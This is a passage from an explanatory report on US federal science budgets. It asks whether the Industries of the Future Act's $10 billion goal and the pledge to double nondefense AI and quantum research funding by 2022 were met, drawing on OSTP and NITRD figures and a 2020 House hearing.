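- a detailed plan to raise spending on all the industries to $10 billion a year by fiscal year 2025;
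- a plan to draw in money from outside the federal government;
- any proposals, including draft laws, needed to carry out these plans.

The Act also created a council of federal officials to advise OSTP on the subject until 1 January 2027.

The act did not provide the $10 billion or require anyone to request it. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost less than $500,000 over five years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2020). The committee's version gave a seat on the new council to OMB, which assembles the president's budget. The final law removed that seat, so the council was not guaranteed a member from OMB.

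### Was the $10 billion goal met?

By the time the report was due, Joe Biden was president. OSTP sent an interim version on 5 May 2021 and the full one on 13 April 2022, when fiscal year 2022 was already half over.

OSTP found that the government had no standard definition of "industries of the future." It drew on earlier lists to compile a list of 13 technologies, adding batteries, cybersecurity, clean technology, plant genetics and others to the Trump administration's five. OSTP's own definition was loose enough to cover all 13.

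No agency tracked spending on most of the 13, so OSTP added up the published totals for three research programs: networking and information technology (which includes AI), quantum information science, and nanotechnology. Together they came to $8.8 billion in fiscal year 2019 and $11.3 billion in fiscal year 2020. By this count, the government had passed the goal before the Act became law. Reaching it from the 2019 level required an increase of only 14 percent.

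OSTP acknowledged that the programs in the total overlap, so a single microelectronics project could count in full under both computing and nanotechnology, which inflates the total. The total is also missing most biotechnology, on which agencies spend billions of dollars a year, because no complete inventory existed. That omission makes the total too low, and OSTP did not estimate the size of either error. The Act had asked about civilian research, but OSTP marked only the AI figures as nondefense.

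Nanotechnology also accounted for $1.6 billion of the $2.5 billion increase between 2019 and 2020. Much of this increase was probably emergency spending on the pandemic, because the figures include supplemental funding for 2020 and 2021, and OSTP counted work on COVID-19 vaccines and tests as nanotechnology. If nanotechnology had stayed at its 2019 level, the total for 2020 would have been about $9.7 billion. Biden's request for 2022 exceeded $10 billion with nanotechnology almost back to normal, but it was only a request and still included the overlaps.

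The Act called for a detailed plan to reach $10 billion. OSTP replied that spending was already above that level and that it looked forward to working with Congress "year by year". The goal therefore had little measurable effect. Because there was no agreed list of industries, OSTP could meet the goal by choosing which spending to count.

### What became of the list

Under Biden, Congress funded a new NSF directorate to turn research into practical uses in fields including AI, quantum systems, biotechnology and advanced communications. In a 2025 letter to Kratsios, by then OSTP director, Trump gave AI, quantum information science and nuclear technology as examples of "critical and emerging technologies", according to the Benton Institute's *A Letter to Michael Kratsios*.

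That November Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into one system for research. The mission's priority fields included quantum science, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing, along with nuclear energy, semiconductors and critical materials. AI had become the tool for working on all of them. The mission resembles the Accelerated Discovery Workflow, a 2020 proposal that Darío Gil had presented to PCAST, and the department put Gil in charge of it.

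## Were federal AI and quantum research budgets doubled by 2022?

Federal spending on quantum research probably reached the administration's target for fiscal year 2022. For civilian AI research, the funding Congress enacted for that year fell 11 percent short, but agencies later reported higher spending, probably just enough to close the gap. Both targets were easier to reach than they sounded because the administration had promised to double its own low budget request rather than existing spending.

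### The pledge and its baseline

In Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2021, released on 10 February 2020, the White House pledged to double research and development spending on nondefense AI and on quantum information science by 2022.

The administration used Trump's fiscal year 2020 requests as its baseline: $973.5 million for AI and $435 million for quantum research. Congress had already appropriated more than that. OSTP published its estimates of the enacted amounts in an August 2020 release, which AIwire reprinted as *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020). OSTP later raised its quantum estimate from $579 million to $588 million in its *Interim Progress Report on the Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2021).

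| Millions of dollars | Nondefense AI | Quantum |
|---|---|---|
| FY2020 request (the baseline) | 973.5 | 435 |
| Target for FY2022 (twice the baseline) | 1,947 | 870 |
| FY2020 enacted, as estimated in August 2020 | 1,118 | 579 |
| Increase needed from enacted level to target | 74% | 50% |
| FY2021 request | 1,503 | 699 |
| FY2021 request compared with baseline | +54% | +61% |
| FY2021 request compared with FY2020 enacted | +34% | +21% |

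So before Trump made the promise, Congress had already supplied a third of the quantum increase and about 15 percent of the AI increase.

The baseline, Trump's 2020 request, was also lower than earlier spending. In its April 2022 report to Congress, OSTP put actual spending in fiscal year 2019 at $1.115 billion for AI and $449 million for quantum research. If the figures are comparable, the request would have cut AI research by 13 percent and quantum research by 3 percent. Part of the promised increase would then only have reversed these cuts.

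The quantum baseline included money from the Defense Department, so in practice the word "nondefense" applied only to AI.

### How the government counted AI research

The executive order that launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019 called for a count of civilian AI research. The job went to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across federal agencies.

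NITRD already sorted this research into categories such as robotics, cybersecurity and data management. It added a category for AI, but much AI research takes place in programs with another main purpose, so NITRD asked agencies for two amounts. "Core AI" covers programs mainly about AI, such as machine learning, computer vision, language processing and chips designed for neural networks. The "AI crosscut" covers AI research that agencies report under other categories, such as work on robots, large datasets or how people interact with machines.

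Including the second group greatly increased the total. Of the $1.5 billion requested for fiscal year 2021, $912 million was core AI and $590.5 million came from other categories, according to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*. The second group made the most difference to the total for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) lists $525 million of AI research at NIH in fiscal year 2021, of which only $178 million was core AI.

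Each agency has to decide how much of a medical data program, for example, counts as AI. As AI methods spread through other fields, the total can grow even if Congress adds no money. The published totals do not show how much of the growth after 2020 happened this way. NITRD warned that its AI figures were comparable only with its other AI figures, so they cannot be compared with the Obama administration's estimate for 2015.

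### The request for fiscal year 2021

Most of the proposed AI increase was for NSF. The White House asked for more than $830 million for AI research and institutes there, over 70 percent more than it had requested a year earlier. NSF's increase was roughly $340 million, out of a proposed increase of $530 million for all civilian agencies.

The Energy Department's Office of Science was to receive $125 million for AI, up $54 million. NIH would spend $50 million on new research into chronic diseases using AI and related methods. NIST would more than double its AI research spending to $53 million, and the Agriculture Department's would rise from $4 million to $112 million, according to AI Business' *White House to increase non-defense AI spending to $1.5b in 2021*. Some of the Agriculture Department's increase could go to other technology, because the White House described a $100 million grant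 program there as supporting advanced farm technology "including AI".

For quantum research, the White House asked for $230 million at NSF, about double its previous request, and $237 million at the Energy Department's Office of Science, an increase of nearly $70 million. The Energy Department's share included $25 million for early work on a quantum internet, a network that would link quantum computers and other quantum devices.

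The administration also requested more for military AI, which did not count toward the pledge. DARPA would receive $459 million and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center $290 million.

In August 2020 the administration said in its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Information Science Research and Development Summary* that it was "well on its way" to doubling both budgets by 2022. That was true of the funding it had requested, but even if Congress had granted the whole request, AI funding would have had to rise by another 30 percent in a single year to reach the target, and quantum funding by 24 percent.

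### The February 2020 hearing

Droegemeier defended the request before the House Science Committee on 27 February 2020, in his first appearance there as OSTP director. The request was the first for which he had signed the memorandum of research priorities.

Droegemeier told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that Trump was seeking $142.2 billion for federal research and development, a "significant 6 percent increase" over the previous year's request. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's Democratic chair, called this "a creative use of math that has not fooled us". She said Congress had rejected the previous request and appropriated more, so the new one was really a 9 percent cut. *A Review of the Administration's Federal Research and Development Budget Proposal* (2021) contains the transcript.

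Both percentages were correct, but Johnson's better showed what would happen to research if Congress agreed to the request. A 9 percent cut meant about $14 billion less than the enacted level. The proposed increases for AI and quantum research came to about $0.5 billion above that level.

Johnson supported those increases but objected to the cuts that would pay for them. At NSF, cuts to other research and to education more than offset the new money, leaving the agency with 6.5 percent less overall. The administration also wanted to cut $4.5 billion from the Energy Department's nondefense research and to abolish ARPA-E, an agency that funds early-stage energy technology. Sean Casten, another Democrat, compared Droegemeier's 6 percent to a small raise that a boss expects thanks for after halving someone's salary.

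Johnson also asked how the country would staff the new industries if the government cut science and technology education. The White House had promised an extra $50 million at NSF to train people for AI and quantum work, with a focus on community colleges and colleges that serve minority students. But according to Johnson, the same budget halved an NSF research program for historically Black colleges and cut a program for Hispanic-serving institutions by nearly 70 percent. Droegemeier did not defend the individual cuts, but replied that the government spent about $2.9 billion a year on some 160 poorly coordinated education programs and that the administration was trying to align them.

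Droegemeier mainly argued that a budget has to set priorities. When Lizzie Fletcher, a Democrat, asked about cuts to environmental research, he said that "other things of lesser priority do have to maybe move aside". He told Paul Tonko, another Democrat, that the administration had concentrated on its priorities, naming AI, quantum research and nuclear energy. He also said that the federal government funded only part of American research, whose total he put at about $600 billion a year, and that partnerships with companies and nonprofits could stretch public money further. Tonko answered that larger federal contributions would attract more private money, so cutting them made little sense.

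Members of both parties wanted to roughly double research budgets over time, but the White House had made agencies plan for cuts. Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist, said that when Congress then provided more money, the agencies might lack good projects to spend it on. Droegemeier said that agencies knew what Congress had given them before and were not "caught flat-footed". He conceded that they had not planned for doubled budgets overall, but said a lot of planning had gone into the increases for AI and quantum research.

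Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, praised the pledge to double the research budgets. But he too reminded his colleagues that the request was only the start and that Congress would decide.

Droegemeier also discussed the risks of AI at the hearing. He repeated his earlier point about public trust and, citing a recent remark by the military, said that people had to be "able to turn it off" if they saw a problem. He credited Kratsios with leading the work on rules for AI.

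### Did AI research reach the target?

Biden proposed the budget for the target year. He requested $1.670 billion for civilian AI research, $277 million below the target, according to OSTP's April 2022 report. NITRD later gave a percentage that implies a request of about $1.74 billion, which was also below the target.

Congress enacted the year's budget in March 2022. NITRD's table of spending by agency shows $2.550 billion for AI, including $822 million for DARPA, the armed services and other parts of the Defense Department. Excluding these leaves a civilian total of $1.728 billion, $219 million short of the target. Adding the $73 million that NITRD lists separately for the National AI Research Institutes would not close the gap, even if none of it was already in the total. NITRD's civilian total includes $30 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy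 Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

| Nondefense AI, millions of dollars | Request | Estimate after Congress acted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2019 | – | – | 1,115 |
| FY2020 | 973.5 | 1,118 | 1,437 |
| FY2021 | 1,503 | 1,539 | 1,754 |
| FY2022 (target 1,947) | 1,670 | 1,728 | 2,914 including defense |

NITRD later put actual AI spending for fiscal year 2022 at $2.914 billion. This is three times the baseline, but the two numbers measure different things because NITRD had begun to include the Defense Department in its AI total. It had said that its future comparisons would also include the department.

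If defense spending stayed at $822 million, civilian agencies spent an estimated $2.09 billion, well above the target. If defense and civilian spending grew at the same rate, civilian spending was about $1.97 billion, barely above it. Civilian spending missed the target only if defense spending exceeded $967 million.

That is possible, because more military organizations were reporting AI research. The Army reported none for 2021 and $75 million for 2022, and the Space Force and the Missile Defense Agency later began reporting it too. But civilian spending had also exceeded the first estimates, by 29 percent in 2020 and 14 percent in 2021. To reach the target in 2022, it needed to exceed the estimate by only 13 percent. It is therefore more likely than not that agencies spent enough, although the budget Congress passed had not appeared to provide enough.

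### Did quantum research reach the target?

Biden requested $877 million for quantum research in fiscal year 2022, just above the $870 million target. The request does not show how much was spent, but spending had risen from $449 million in 2019 to $672 million in 2020, and OSTP estimated $793 million for 2021. A further increase of 10 percent would have met the target.

The main doubt is whether the baseline and later figures are comparable. The baseline covered the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NIST and NSF. OSTP's later figures combine work authorized by the National Quantum Initiative Act with other federal quantum research, and may cover more agencies. Some of the apparent growth could come from this difference in coverage.

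### The goal in law

The choice of baseline also affected OSTP's response to the Industries of the Future Act, which called for a plan to meet the doubling goal. OSTP's interim report in May 2021 used Trump's 2020 budget request as its baseline, but its full report in April 2022 used actual 2019 spending.

Biden's request for 2022 raised AI research by 50 percent and quantum research by 95 percent from 2019 levels, or 63 percent for the two together, so it doubled neither. OSTP called the combined increase "well above the norm" for federal research and offered no plan for reaching the full doubling.

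### Who was responsible for the increase?

Most of the growth in AI research spending came before Biden's first budget. By fiscal year 2021, civilian agencies were spending $1.754 billion, which was 80 percent of the way from the baseline to the target. The Trump administration had set the goal, begun tracking the spending and asked for large increases. Droegemeier helped set the priorities and defended them in public.

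Congress exceeded Trump's 2020 request for both AI and quantum research, and in 2021 agencies spent about $250 million more on AI than he had sought. However, NSF, the center of Trump's plan, reported $674 million for AI in 2021, well below the $830 million requested, and NIST received about three-fifths of its proposed amount. The Agriculture Department and the Energy Department's Office of Science both spent more than Trump had proposed.

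The Biden administration kept AI and quantum research as priorities but had less success with Congress in the target year, 2022. FedScoop reported that the administration proposed a $494 million increase for all of NSF's computing work, including AI. According to NITRD's figures, NSF's enacted funding for this work in 2022 was only about $12 million more than it had spent the year before.

### Spending after 2022

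Federal funding for AI research, including defense, rose 7 percent to $3.122 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to NITRD. Congress enacted an estimated $2.978 billion for 2024, and Biden requested $3.316 billion for 2025. The apparent fall in 2024 may not be real, since actual spending has usually exceeded the first estimate. But funding for the National AI Research Institutes fell sharply on these figures, from $119 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024.

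PCAST had wanted much faster growth. Its 2020 proposal would have raised civilian AI research funding to $5 billion by 2025. Biden's request for that year was a third lower, even though it included military research.
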